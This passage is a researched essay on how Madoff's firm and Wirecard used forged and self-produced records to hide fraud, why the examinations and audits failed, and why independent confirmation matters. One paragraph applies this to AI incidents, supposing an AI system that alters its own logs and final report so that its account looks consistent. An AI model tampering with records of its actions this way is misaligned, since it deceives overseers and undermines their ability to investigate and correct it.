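# Fabricated Records in the Madoff and Wirecard Frauds, Independent Confirmation, and the Investigation of AI Incidents

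## Two frauds and the records that hid them

The Madoff and Wirecard frauds were among the largest financial frauds of the past half-century. Bernard Madoff, a New York stockbroker, took in clients' money for decades and sent them statements of trades he never made. Wirecard, a German company that processed card payments, reported €1.9 billion in bank accounts that did not exist. Accountants or regulators looked at both companies' documents for years and accepted them, although a direct question to an outside institution would have exposed either fraud.

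Madoff's fraud came to light because he confessed. On 10 December 2008 he told two senior employees of his firm, Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities LLC (BLMIS), that its business of managing clients' money was "one big lie". The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced his arrest the next day in *Investment Adviser and Former Chairman of NASDAQ Stock Market Arrested* (2008). BLMIS had just sent out its November statements, which showed $64.8 billion in about 4,800 client accounts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, in *United States of America v. Bernard L. Madoff* (2009), the firm held only a small fraction of that.

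On 18 June 2020, Wirecard told investors in *Date for publication of annual and consolidated financial statements 2019 delayed* (2020) that its auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), could not obtain enough evidence for €1.9 billion of cash, about a quarter of the balance sheet. Four days later, the company conceded in *Statement of the Management Board about the current situation of the Company* (2020) that there was a "prevailing likelihood" that the money did not exist.

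### Madoff's firm, 1960 to 2008

Madoff founded his firm in 1960. Two of its businesses were real. It made markets in shares, meaning it stood ready to buy and sell them, and it traded on its own account. The third business, managing money for clients, was a Ponzi scheme, in which the operator pays withdrawals out of other investors' deposits and calls the payments returns. Madoff also served for a time as chairman of the NASDAQ stock market, which must have made the third business look sounder.

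Nobody has established when the fraud began. Prosecutors charged Madoff with fraud from at least the 1980s, but in a separate document charging several of his employees, the U.S. Department of Justice dated the first fake trades in client accounts to the early 1970s or earlier. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers and investment advisers, received detailed complaints about the firm over many years. The SEC's inspector general concluded that the agency could have uncovered the scheme at any time from June 1992 onward if it had followed up on those complaints properly (SEC, 2009).

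According to *United States v. Bernard L. Madoff and Related Cases*, a Justice Department summary, prosecutors filed eleven charges against Madoff on 10 March 2009, he pleaded guilty to all of them two days later, and Judge Denny Chin sentenced him to 150 years on 29 June. Madoff died in prison in 2021.

The figures given for the size of Madoff's fraud measure different things. On the day he confessed, Madoff guessed that losses were $50 billion. The last statements, for November, showed a total of $64.8 billion. About $45 billion of that was fictitious profit, according to Fortune (2018), which leaves about $20 billion that clients had paid in and not got back. The lawyer whom a court appointed to wind up the firm based each client's claim on the cash they had put in minus the cash they had taken out. Some clients wanted him to honor the November statements instead. A federal appeals court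 sided with him in August 2011, according to the Madoff Trustee, and refused to value claims using documents that Madoff's staff had made up. By 31 January 2026 he had recovered about $15.4 billion, according to the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), which covers customers of failed brokerages.

### Wirecard, 1999 to 2020

Wirecard started in 1999 and had its headquarters in Aschheim, outside Munich. It handled card payments for merchants and later joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. For 2018 it reported revenue of about €2 billion.

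Wirecard said that part of that business ran through partner companies, which processed payments for merchants it referred to them in countries where it had no license of its own. This was its third-party acquiring (TPA) business, and the €1.9 billion was supposedly money from it, held in bank accounts that a trustee managed for Wirecard. Kahn (2020), in *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing*, reports that the money was supposedly in a bank in Singapore at first and in banks in the Philippines from 2019. The accounting firm KPMG began a special investigation in 2019, after the Financial Times had published allegations about Wirecard's accounts, and could not confirm that the money existed.

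By June 2020 Wirecard's annual accounts were overdue. On 18 June the company warned that lenders could call in about €2 billion of loans if it could not produce certified accounts by the next day. It missed the deadline, and its chief executive, Markus Braun, resigned on 19 June. In its 22 June statement on the missing cash, Wirecard also withdrew its preliminary results for 2019 and for early 2020, said it had described the TPA business incorrectly, and said it was still examining whether, and to what extent, that business had existed. Fortune (2020) reported that the shares lost almost 90% of their value in under a week. The company filed for insolvency before the end of June.

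Braun and two other former managers have been on trial in Munich since December 2022. *Wirecard* (2026), a news-agency report published in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung on 3 December, says the court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, though the date could still slip. The report treats it as beyond doubt that the accounts were false. It puts the missing sum at €1.7 billion, while Wirecard's own figure is €1.9 billion. The defendants dispute who falsified the accounts and who knew. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai, has largely confirmed the charges, while the former chief accountant denies taking part.

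Braun says he knew nothing and that a group around Jan Marsalek, a board member who disappeared in 2020, diverted the money. The judges have called his claim to be a victim baseless, as the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* reported in September 2026. Prosecutors say that Wirecard booked sham revenue and profits it never earned. Nobody can tell from a balance sheet alone whether missing money was stolen or never existed.

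### Audits, examinations and forensic investigations

Three kinds of outsider may look into a company's records, and each of them is after something different.

In a financial audit, the company's managers prepare the financial statements and an independent accountant gives an opinion on them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. In PCAOB's *AS 1000*, its standard on the auditor's general duties, the auditor's task is to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the statements contain no material misstatement, whether from error or from fraud. A misstatement is material if it is big enough to matter to someone who relies on the statements. (The standard is more recent than both frauds, and German rules governed EY's audits of Wirecard, but the basic ideas are common to both countries.)

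Reasonable assurance means a high level of confidence that falls short of certainty. An earlier standard, PCAOB's *AS 1001*, attributed the shortfall to the nature of audit evidence and the characteristics of fraud. An auditor usually tests a selection of items, and a forger makes documents to pass those tests. After Wirecard collapsed, EY defended itself by arguing that even very robust procedures may miss an elaborate fraud with accomplices in several countries. That is true, but it is a good defense only for an auditor who took the ordinary steps and was still deceived. Kahn cites an auditor at a rival firm who considered checking a bank balance with the bank to be one of the most ordinary steps in an audit.

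The PCAOB also asks auditors for "professional skepticism", which includes assuming neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence must either resign or decline to give an opinion.

The SEC examines brokers, investment advisers and other registered firms to see whether they are following the rules and meeting their obligations to clients, and it decides what to examine based on its estimate of risk. Its examiners do not give investors an opinion on whether a firm's accounts are true. An examination can be quite narrow, so a firm can get a clean result on the question examined even if nobody has checked whether its assets exist.

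A forensic investigation, such as KPMG's at Wirecard, starts from a specific allegation. The investigators try to find out whether it is true, usually in far more detail than an audit would, and consider the possibility of forgery from the start. But unless they are police or prosecutors, they mostly depend on the company and its partners to provide evidence, and they may be able to report only that they could not confirm what happened.

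### Existence, completeness and the holders of assets

When managers present a set of accounts, they make several claims, which auditors call assertions. Two of the assertions in the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, matter most here. *Existence* (or, for transactions, *occurrence*) is the claim that the recorded assets exist and the recorded transactions happened. *Completeness* is the claim that the records include everything they should.

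Auditors test existence and completeness in opposite directions. To test existence, an auditor picks an entry in the record and looks for the thing it describes. To test completeness, the auditor has to start outside the record, because studying its entries won't reveal one that was left out. The auditor might pick a delivery or a payment, for example, and check whether the record includes it.

Wirecard reported trustee balances that did not exist. Madoff's client statements likewise listed securities that BLMIS did not have, but he also left most of the business out of a form he filed with the SEC in January 2008. On that form he reported between 11 and 25 advisory clients and about $17.1 billion under management, as the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York noted when it announced his arrest. Almost eleven months after the filing, the firm was mailing statements for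 thousands of accounts showing a total of $64.8 billion. One client can hold several accounts, and balances grow, but the gap is far too large for either to explain.

*Audit evidence* is all the information an auditor uses to reach a conclusion, including information that contradicts the managers. According to the PCAOB, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that arrives through somebody else. The PCAOB also warns that collecting more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality, and this warning fits both frauds well.

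Whether an outside source exists depends on who holds the assets. A *custodian* is an institution that keeps securities or cash for their owner and records what it holds. If an investment adviser uses a separate custodian, the client has two sets of books to compare. Madoff's clients had only one set, because BLMIS claimed to hold their securities itself. Madoff stated this in the same SEC filing, and the U.S. Department of Justice later charged the statement as a separate crime, because there were almost no securities to hold. A check was still possible at the Depository Trust Company (DTC), the central US depository whose records show which securities each member firm holds.

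A *trustee* holds property in its own name for the benefit of somebody else. The trustee is the bank's customer for a trustee account, and the bank may have no dealings with the company that claims the money. Wirecard's claim to €1.9 billion was therefore true only if the cash was in the bank and the trustee was holding it for Wirecard. Auditors treat the second condition as a separate assertion, called rights and obligations. The notice of 18 June 2020 put both conditions in doubt.

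The standard way to reach an outside holder is *external confirmation*, a reply about a balance or transaction that the auditor gets directly from an outside party, through a channel the company does not control. A bank statement the company hands over is not an external confirmation, even if the bank issued it. The PCAOB (2023) calls the person or institution that the auditor asks the *confirming party*. Its current rules, *AS 2310*, apply to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

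An outside party's name on a document does not prove that the document is genuine either. Both Philippine banks in the Wirecard affair denied that Wirecard was a client. Yet Accountancy Age's *EY's Wirecard audit exposes potential fraud* cites reports that the signature of an assistant manager at one bank appeared on documents connected with Wirecard, and that the other bank had accused one of its own marketing officers of forging a certificate.

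### Consistent records and true ones

Records can be consistent with one another and still be false. Madoff's staff wrote both the trade confirmations, which tell a client what the broker has bought or sold, and the monthly statements. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the returns on those statements matched the returns Madoff had promised. A client could have checked every confirmation against the statements and found no discrepancy, but this would have tested only whether the staff had copied the figures correctly, not whether anyone had bought any shares.

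A document is evidence that a trade happened only if the document would be less likely to exist without the trade. An office that invents trades is about as likely to produce a trade slip as an office that makes them. Once the slip exists, either office will almost certainly produce a matching statement, so the statement adds almost no evidence, and neither does a tenth or a thousandth matching document. A record at a depository is stronger evidence, because a made-up trade does not put shares there.

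Comparing records with each other is still useful because honest companies make mistakes and careless forgers contradict themselves. The PCAOB requires auditors to follow up when evidence from one source conflicts with evidence from another. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, if only a typing error, but agreement between records is much weaker evidence when one party could have written both.

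It therefore helps to sort records by who controls them. A *self-produced record* is one that the subject of an investigation wrote, supplied or could have altered. An *independent record* is one that a party outside the subject's control made and kept, and that the investigator obtained directly from that party. Most self-produced records are accurate, but an investigator needs another source to establish that any particular one is.

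The same question comes up when an AI system does something harmful or unexpected and its own logs are the main evidence. A system that can run commands and edit files may have written, or been able to change, the log, the explanation of its actions and the final report. If all three agree, the system's account is consistent, but investigators still need a record from outside the system's control to find out whether that account is true.

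## How Madoff's firm manufactured trades and supporting documents

Madoff's staff started with the profit a client was supposed to have made, searched old market prices for a trade that would have produced it, and then printed the paperwork. *Expert Report of Bruce G. Dubinsky* (Dubinsky, 2024) gives the most detailed account of the method. Dubinsky is a forensic accountant whom lawyers for the firm's court-appointed trustee hired in 2011, so he worked for one side in the litigation. But he had the firm's notes, ledgers and backup tapes, and he got a copy of its client-account computer running again.

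### A trade from August 1983

Until the early 1990s, most clients' statements showed a strategy called *convertible arbitrage*. In real convertible arbitrage, a trader buys a convertible security, a bond or preferred share that the holder can exchange for a set number of the company's ordinary shares. The trader also sells the ordinary shares short, by selling borrowed shares and replacing them later. If the convertible costs less than the shares it can be exchanged for, the difference is profit.

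Madoff's staff had a handwritten routine of about eleven steps for inventing such trades. David Kugel, a trader at the firm who later pleaded guilty, testified that about once a week they gave him an amount of money and a return to reach, and he supplied old prices that fitted. They kept the usable securities and dates on about 1,100 index cards. A clerk then did the sums on an adding machine. One of the tapes that survive is for the account of the Miscork Corp #2 Retirement Plan, which supposedly traded in a company called Flagship Banks. In condensed form, the sums went like this:

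1. The clerk divided the money available by the price of Flagship's convertible preferred shares, $38.50, and got 5,028 shares at a cost of $193,578.00.
2. The target return was 2.5% a month. Over the length of the trade, which the figures imply was six weeks, that made a profit of $7,259.18.
3. The preferred shares would convert into 6,487 ordinary shares and a fraction of another.
4. To reach the target profit, the client had to have sold the ordinary shares at an average of $30.96.
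5. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so nobody could have sold at $30.96. The clerk mixed two possible prices instead, with 4,250 shares at $31 and 2,237 at $30.875.
6. With $19.45 for the fraction of a share, the sales came to $200,836.83 and the profit to $7,258.83, which was 35 cents below the target.

The client's August statement listed the purchase, the two sales and the $19.45. A client who checked the sums would have found them correct, because the clerk had chosen the sale prices to make them work. The untidy split between two prices may have made the trade look more genuine. The evidence of fabrication was on the adding-machine tape, which the client never saw. It showed the profit filled in at step 2, and a real trader cannot know the profit before selling.

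### Split-strike conversion and House 17

This method was too slow after 1992, when the SEC took action against firms that collected investors' money for Madoff and many of their investors then opened accounts with him directly. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2009), filed in a civil suit against two of his programmers, he then had hundreds of accounts to manage, possibly more than 1,000.

Madoff now claimed to use a strategy called *split-strike conversion*. He said he bought about 35 to 50 stocks from the S&P 100, an index of 100 of the largest US companies, and that together they would closely follow the index. He said he also bought put options on the index, which pay out if it falls below a set level, and sold call options, which cost the seller money if it rises above a second, higher level. The puts would limit the client's losses and the calls would limit the gains, while the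 money from selling the calls would cover part of the cost of the puts. Between trades, he said, he kept the money in US Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt.

Real investors use this strategy too. It made forgery easier because every client could own the same basket on paper, and only the size had to differ.

Scott's *Sealed Complaint*, the sworn statement with which an FBI agent charged the same two programmers in 2009, describes the routine. Frank DiPascali, who ran the client business day-to-day, built model baskets from past prices and tracked how each would have performed. When Madoff decided to "enter the market", he could use prices from a day or more before the decision. He and DiPascali picked favorable prices with hindsight, but they tried to stay within each stock's actual price range that day and to choose stocks traded heavily enough that nobody would question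 the size of the supposed trades.

DiPascali or an assistant then typed the basket into a file on a personal computer and transferred it to House 17, the staff's name for the IBM computer that handled client accounts. Programs on House 17 divided the basket among clients according to their account balances. They printed a separate confirmation for each stock in each account, and later the monthly statements. Some weeks later, the staff "sold" the basket in the same way. The SEC alleged that the confirmations alone came to hundreds of thousands of pages several times a year.

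The firm's real trading businesses ran on a different computer, House 5. It received trades from a live trading system, collected DTC's records of what the firm held, and printed "break sheets" listing any differences between those records and the firm's own. House 17 did none of this, although Scott noted that someone could have programmed it to collect DTC's data too. So the firm knew how to check its books against an outside source, and regularly did so for its real trades.

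Some accounts still fell short of the return Madoff wanted, so the staff added trades to them in December. They called these trades B.SCHUPT, from a Yiddish word for "push". In December 2003, DiPascali signed instructions covering 29 accounts. One showed a return of 9.63% for the year by the end of November, against a target of 18%. The staff added options supposedly bought for $6,045 and sold on 31 December for $21,105, which raised the account's return for the year to 17.73%.

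They could also revise old statements with a program called STMTPro, which restored an earlier month's data, let an operator change any entry and printed a new statement. Some statements listed trades dated in an earlier month. Dubinsky counted 14,749 of these backdated trades in 893 accounts between December 1995 and November 2008. One statement from March 1998 included trades dated as far back as April 1997. Many of the backdated trades were missing from the earlier months' statements, so a client who had kept those statements could have caught some of them.

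### Records made for reviewers

The ordinary House 17 records were good enough for clients, but they had flaws that an examiner might notice. From 1987 to 2008, they listed the same counterparty, "Clearing Banks", for practically every trade and omitted the time of day. The holdings also did not match DTC's records. Madoff's staff therefore made a second set of records when outsiders came to inspect them.

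Madoff's staff were manufacturing trades by 1992. That year the SEC was investigating Avellino & Bienes, a firm that owed its investors at least $29.8 million more than it appeared to have. Madoff's staff opened a new account for the firm, number 1A0053, and recorded about $65.9 million of gains in it on trades backdated as far as November 1989. But they normally numbered accounts in the order they opened them. Account 1A0052 dated from May 1992 and 1A0054 from September 1992, so 1A0053 could hardly have been trading in 1989.

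The work became much more elaborate from 2004. Two articles in 2001 had drawn attention to Madoff's business, one of them questioning how steady his returns were, and between 2004 and 2008 the SEC and a European accounting firm reviewed it at least five times. According to the two complaints, Madoff and DiPascali had the programmers, Jerome O'Hara and George Perez, write a set of "special" programs for House 17, many with file names beginning "SPCL". The complaints are allegations, and they rely partly on DiPascali, who had pleaded guilty and hoped for a lighter sentence. They also draw on dated comments that O'Hara and Perez left in the program code, including one by Perez from December 2005 that begins "SEC HERE".

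The programs cut the client list from thousands to fewer than 20 and renamed the account holders, so that "ABC Fund" might become "XYZ Financial Institution" acting for ABC Fund. These changes supported the story that outside banks held the clients' securities and BLMIS only carried out the trades, which would explain why DTC had no record of the securities under BLMIS's name. New versions of the account statements showed no securities at month-end. The clients' own copies showed BLMIS holding the securities, so an examiner who obtained a client's copy would have had two conflicting versions.

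The firm then fabricated the *trade blotter*, a broker's daily list of its purchases and sales. For the SEC's reviews, the programs split each share trade into as many as 15 pieces and gave each piece a random time during London trading hours. They also changed each transaction number by subtracting the two-digit number formed by its third and fourth digits, so 98765 became 98689 (98765 − 76). Another program generated a fake time for the client's order, shortly before each trade.

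The programs also picked a counterparty at random for each trade, from a list that depended on which reviewer would receive the records. Records for the SEC named European firms and those for the European accounting firm named American ones, because Madoff thought each reviewer was less likely to contact companies on the other side of the Atlantic. Account number FN600 belonged to a European firm in one version and to the American broker A.G. Edwards in another. Some programs tested whether their results were random enough. If Madoff or DiPascali still saw a suspicious pattern, the programmers had to revise the code.

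Dubinsky ran a later program of this kind himself. For one stock, Abbott Laboratories, its input was a total of 1,039,261 shares at an average price of $48.41. The program broke this into many orders of random size, at prices that varied by a few cents, while keeping the total and the average the same. When Dubinsky ran it again, he got a different set of orders with the same total and average. According to an internal email from May 2008, the staff needed about 600,000 random orders covering the previous 16 months. A program can generate a list that long with almost no more effort than a one-page summary, although faking it would be far harder for a clerk with an adding machine.

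The most important forgeries were imitations of DTC's reports, because they seemed to come from outside the firm. O'Hara's program DTC17EOM, which Scott dated to January 2004, took the real file of BLMIS's holdings from a House 5 backup tape, added the special clients' invented holdings, and printed the result in DTC's format. The staff copied the layout from a genuine 1996 report, and someone complained in handwritten notes about how hard it was to match the type size. Scott also alleged that Madoff and DiPascali planned to take genuine London Stock Exchange emails acknowledging files about the firm's real trades and attach them to false reports of client trades on the same dates.

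The firm's files also held more than 160 typed documents that looked like DTC screens. One, supposedly from the afternoon of 30 November 2006, showed 8,550,017 shares of AT&T, but DTC's own records for that day showed 4,378. The file's metadata showed that it was created on 19 December, nearly three weeks after the time on the screen.

### The programmers

In April 2006, according to the complaints, O'Hara and Perez tried to delete 218 of the 225 special programs from House 17. Copies remained on the monthly backup tapes, which the FBI later examined. Both men also closed their accounts with Madoff that April. O'Hara received nearly $1 million and Perez about $289,000.

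In September they told Madoff that they would stop writing programs to produce false records. O'Hara's handwritten notes of the confrontation include "I won't lie any longer." The SEC alleged that Madoff responded by having DiPascali offer them as much money as it took to keep them quiet. They got pay rises of about 25% and bonuses of more than $60,000 each. When DiPascali wanted false reports for the European accounting firm in 2008, they refused to produce the reports themselves but changed the programs so that he and others could.

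These details come from the 2009 complaints. Both men were convicted of securities fraud and related offenses on 24 March 2014, after a criminal trial at which Dubinsky served as an expert witness. The verdicts established their guilt, but not every detail in the complaints. Scott, for instance, left open whether one or both of them had tried to delete the programs.

### Traces in the records

Dubinsky compared the client statements with published market data. For the split-strike period, from January 2000 to November 2008, he found these impossibilities:

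| What was impossible | How often |
|---|---|
| Share price outside the day's range | 99,972 account entries, from 496 distinct transactions |
| Option price outside the day's range | 34,501 account entries, involving 49 distinct options |
| More shares of a company than the whole market traded that day | 912 cases on 105 days |
| Settlement (completion of the trade) at a weekend | 7,736 trades |
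| Settlement on a market holiday | 37 trades |

For example, the trustee, Irving Picard (2025), told the court in *Trustee's Statement of Material Facts in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* that the statements together showed 17,709,440 shares of General Electric changing hands on 13 September 2000, when the whole market traded 7,604,800. The discrepancies were much worse in the older convertible trades. In the months Dubinsky tested, 407 of 432 trades were larger than the entire market's volume in that security that day.

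These totals make the fraud look easier to spot than it was. To see that the General Electric trades were too large, somebody had to add up thousands of accounts. A client saw only one or a few of them, and a reviewer with the special list saw fewer than 20, so the short list weakened this check as well as hiding the size of the business. There were also fewer distinct price errors than the total suggests, because the 99,972 entries came from 496 transactions that House 17 had repeated across many accounts. The weekend dates were the easiest to catch. Trades supposedly settled in 3,732 accounts on Saturday 8 January 2000, and any of those clients could have found the error by checking the date on a calendar.

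Pomerantz (2025), in *Expert Report of Dr. Steve Pomerantz*, another analysis for the trustee, gives a better idea of what a price check would have found. Of the 12,580 share transactions he examined from 1999 to 2008, only 149, or 1.2%, were priced outside the day's range. Ninety-one of these were in 2003, and none were among the 2,155 transactions in 2007 and 2008. The 149 errors added less than $55,000 in fictitious gains altogether, so they look more like mistakes than the way Madoff produced his returns.

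An examiner who drew 25 of those 12,580 trades at random would have had about a one in four chance of finding at least one impossible price, and would have needed almost 60 trades for an even chance. A single bad price also looks like a typing error. Impossible prices were more common among options but still rare, at 32 of 890 transactions. The rate for Treasury bills was 43.8%, but it dropped to 4.3% if Pomerantz allowed a margin of a tenth of a percentage point, as an examiner who knew that price sources differ slightly might well have done.

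Checking every trade would have exposed the errors, but the other 98.8% of share transactions, which were also false, would still have passed. A stock's published price is an independent record of the market, but it doesn't show whether BLMIS took part, and a forger can look it up before writing the trade slip.

The overall pattern was more suspicious than most individual trades. Between 1996 and 2008, clients' average annual return stayed between about 10% and 20%, while the S&P 100 ranged from a gain of 31% to a loss of 37%. By volume, 83% of the supposed share purchases were below the day's average price and 72% of the sales were above it. For the firm's real trading, both figures were close to 50%. Dubinsky points out that if the trades had been real, such good prices would have suggested *front-running*, in which a broker uses knowledge of other customers' orders to trade ahead of them.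 Someone who noticed the pattern could therefore have investigated front-running instead of fabrication.

### The firm's auditor and the feeder funds

BLMIS's outside auditor was Friehling & Horowitz, a three-person accounting firm with old ties to Madoff's family. Jerome Horowitz had once worked for the accounting practice of Madoff's father-in-law, and David Friehling took over the audit when Horowitz retired. Under SEC rules, auditors are not independent if they keep more than $500,000 in accounts with the broker they audit. The accounts of Friehling and his wife showed an average of at least $6.2 million between 1983 and 2008.

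The financial reports that BLMIS filed were incomplete in ways that gave an auditor many reasons to ask questions. In its report for December 2005, the lines for money owed to and by customers were empty, although the firm had thousands of customers. A year later the firm reported cash of $4.9 million, while the main bank account for client money and its overnight deposits came to about $295 million. To find the unreported cash, an auditor would have had to ask the banks about every account in the firm's name.

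Investigators found several versions of a standard audit opinion on the computer of a BLMIS employee, who was listed as the files' creator, along with instructions about which versions to use. They also found cases of unused Friehling & Horowitz stationery at BLMIS. BLMIS could easily have written its own audit reports, though this evidence does not prove that it did. The SEC (2009) charged Friehling and his firm, and on 3 November 2009 he pleaded guilty to securities fraud and related offenses.

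Much of Madoff's money came through *feeder funds*, which collected it from their own investors and handed it to him. The funds' auditors, some of them much larger than Friehling's firm, needed evidence that the investments existed, but the supposed custodian of money placed with Madoff was BLMIS itself. If an auditor wrote to BLMIS to confirm a balance, the reply came from a party outside the fund, but that party was committing the fraud. BLMIS's audited accounts were no better as a check, since they depended on Friehling.

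The complaints against the programmers describe one serious attempt to verify the statements, though they do not cover how each fund's auditor tested its balances. A European bank had about $2 billion with Madoff on behalf of as many as eight customers. It hired auditors from a European branch of a Big Four accounting firm to review BLMIS in 2005 and 2008. The auditors wanted to know, among other things, where the assets were. Scott alleged that when their representatives visited during the 2005 review, BLMIS staff showed them imitation DTC reports. DTC was the right institution to consult, but the auditors needed to get the information directly from it.

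## The outside checks that the SEC did not make on Madoff

The European auditors relied on what Madoff's staff showed them, but the SEC could have gone to DTC directly. Between 1992 and 2006, the SEC conducted three examinations and two investigations that touched on his money management business. H. David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, told the Senate Banking Committee in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) that the agency's staff never verified Madoff's trades with an independent third party.

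Kotz had started work within days of Madoff's confession. His office, the SEC Office of Inspector General, searched about 3.7 million emails, interviewed 122 people, and issued a 457-page account of the SEC's failure (OIG-509) on 31 August 2009. A month later, it published *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), or Report 468, for which consultants from FTI Consulting reviewed the 2004 and 2005 examinations and made some of the checks that the examiners had skipped.

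### The complaints

Kotz counted six substantive complaints about Madoff between June 1992 and December 2008. The most detailed came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, who sent versions of it to the SEC in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. In the last version, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", he listed about 30 warning signs and wrote that it was "highly likely" that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme.

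Several of the complaints concerned options, which Madoff's strategy required in enormous amounts. In May 2003, a hedge fund manager told the SEC that Madoff's supposed trades were inconsistent with the volume that the Chicago options exchange had reported. In April 2004, SEC examiners inspecting a different firm found internal emails in which employees reasoned that if the exchange was too small for Madoff's trades, he had to be trading options privately. The employees could not imagine who would take the other side of so many trades.

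Those employees had worked from public information. Outsiders like them could argue that Madoff's trades were impossible, but they lacked the SEC's ability to look up the trades in the clearing records.

### 1992: DTC's records, supplied by Madoff

The first complaint concerned Avellino & Bienes, the firm for which Madoff's staff invented a backdated account. The firm had offered "100%" safe investments, and the SEC suspected a Ponzi scheme. All of the firm's money was with Madoff, so the SEC sent examiners to check that he held the securities.

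The examiners visited Madoff on 13 November 1992. According to their memo, the SEC's *Bernard L. Madoff* (1992), he gave them his firm's stock record (its own list of the securities it held) and a DTC statement, both for the previous day. The examiners traced every Avellino & Bienes holding to the stock record, and every holding on the stock record to the DTC statement. The two documents "exactly matched", and the examiners concluded that DTC held all the securities.

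DTC was the right source, but the examiners got both documents from Madoff, so they only compared one of his records with another. Since the trades were invented, the DTC statement was presumably forged too. The perfect match might also have made them suspicious, since a busy broker presumably always has a few differences to list on its break sheets.

A former branch chief recalled, in an interview that the SEC later published, that the investigators were also reassured because an appointed examiner had found more money than investors were claiming. The staff "were satisfied" that there was no Ponzi scheme. The customers of Avellino & Bienes all got their money back, but Kotz pointed out that Madoff could have taken it from his other clients, as any Ponzi scheme does. The repayment was therefore very weak evidence against a Ponzi scheme. Kotz thought that a direct request to DTC would have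 had "an excellent chance" of exposing Madoff that year.

### 2003: the letter to the NASD

The SEC's examination office in Washington did little with the hedge fund manager's complaint for about six months. In December 2003 it received a separate tip that Madoff was front-running (trading ahead of customers' orders), and it opened an examination limited to front-running. The examination plan included a request for data from the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the private body that regulated American brokers and is now called FINRA.

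On 17 December, Walker (2003) sent a colleague a draft of the *NASD Document Request Letter re: Madoff Securities*. The request covered every share trade by Madoff's firm since January 2001, including the time, size and price of each trade and the firm on the other side. With that list, the examiners could have contacted any of those other firms, but they would probably have noticed first that the list was much too short.

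Nobody sent the letter. The examiners later explained that the data would have taken too long to review. Their concern was reasonable for the two or three years of trades they planned to request, since a 1992 SEC memo had put Madoff's firm at up to 5% of the trading in New York Stock Exchange shares on a busy day. But they could have asked for less, and the consultants later used only 14 stocks over four days. Supervisors soon moved the team to a review of mutual funds, and it never went back to Madoff or wrote a closing report.

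### 2005: the reply from Barclays

By the spring of 2005, a team from the SEC's New York office was also examining Madoff, because of the internal emails found the year before. Neither office knew about the other's work until Madoff mentioned it to the New York team in May.

Peter Lamore, one of the New York examiners, had noticed large payments involving Barclays in BLMIS's operating account. He told his supervisor on 3 May that he had asked Madoff about them (Lamore, 2005, *BLM Update*). Madoff consulted his staff and replied that Barclays cleared trades for brokers in London, which means it handled the exchange of shares and money after each trade. Lamore also asked about some oddly labeled credits, including one of $5.548 million marked "No Name Given". Madoff said those also had to do with Barclays.

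The same day, the SEC wrote to Barclays Capital in New York to ask for details of all trading by Fairfield Sentry and Kingate, two of Madoff's feeder funds, and by any account that Madoff controlled. Ashley (2005), Barclays Capital's director of compliance, answered on 16 May that BLMIS had opened an account only that February and had made no relevant transactions in March. Barclays Capital had no customers under the other names in the request. Ashley added that a British affiliate, Barclays Capital Securities Ltd., had a trading relationship with a Madoff company.

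This external confirmation was genuine, but it covered only one month at one Barclays company. Even so, the Kingate funds' statements showed heavy trading in that month, and Ashley had given the SEC the name of the company to ask next.

The SEC never contacted the British affiliate. The assistant director who had made the request assumed that Madoff had traded through the foreign broker, according to the extracts from OIG-509 in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC’s Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*. The examiners did not remember seeing the reply. Later in May, a supervisor told them to confirm how BLMIS carried out and cleared its trades. They asked Madoff and found him "somewhat vague", but relied on his answers.

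### 2006: the DTC account number

Markopolos's 2005 complaint led to an investigation by the SEC's enforcement division, which builds cases against suspected offenders. Simona Suh, a lawyer on the case, testified to the SEC inspector general's staff that she soon learned about the previous summer's examination. The examiners had looked at the same allegations but not referred their findings to her division.

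Suh and her colleagues tried harder than the examiners to get outside evidence. They asked the NASD whether Madoff had any options positions on a particular date, and it reported none, but they did not follow this up. They drafted a letter to his supposed trading partners in Europe but decided not to send it. On 9 May 2006 they asked Barclays Capital for Madoff's account records, in a letter titled *Certain Hedge Fund Trading Practices* (2006). This time the request included Barclays's affiliates worldwide and Madoff's London company. However, Barclays did not have to reply, and the deadline was 24 May, five days after the investigators were due to question Madoff.

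Two days before that interview, an NASD official answered the SEC investigators' "extremely basic questions" about options and advised them to do more homework first. They went ahead on Friday 19 May. The transcript (SEC, 2006) shows that Madoff came without a lawyer. He testified under oath that all his advisory clients' trades cleared through his account at DTC and that DTC held the clients' securities separately. He also gave the investigators the account number.

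Madoff later told Kotz's office that he had expected the SEC's investigators to call DTC on Monday morning and had thought "this will be over". He said he was "astonished" that they never did. Madoff is not a reliable witness, but Kotz agreed with him. ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades* quotes Kotz as saying that, if the SEC had called, it would have "immediately realized" that the trading was nowhere near the volume on the statements. Instead, the investigators spent most of their effort on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether his feeder funds had told their investors enough.

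### What the outside records showed

In 2009 the consultants compared BLMIS's paperwork with records that the SEC could have obtained in 2005. For Madoff's side of the comparison they used client statements and trade confirmations that the New York examiners had already collected. For the other side they used four databases:

| Database | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| DTC | Securities that each member firm holds on a given day | Holdings at foreign custodians |
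| National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC) | Almost all share trades between US brokers, after clearing | Trades in Europe |
| NASDAQ trade reports | Trades that BLMIS reported, including those in New York Stock Exchange shares | Some trades made through other electronic markets; trades in Europe |
| NASD order audit trail | Customers' orders in NASDAQ shares and what happened to them | New York Stock Exchange shares; the firm's trades for itself |

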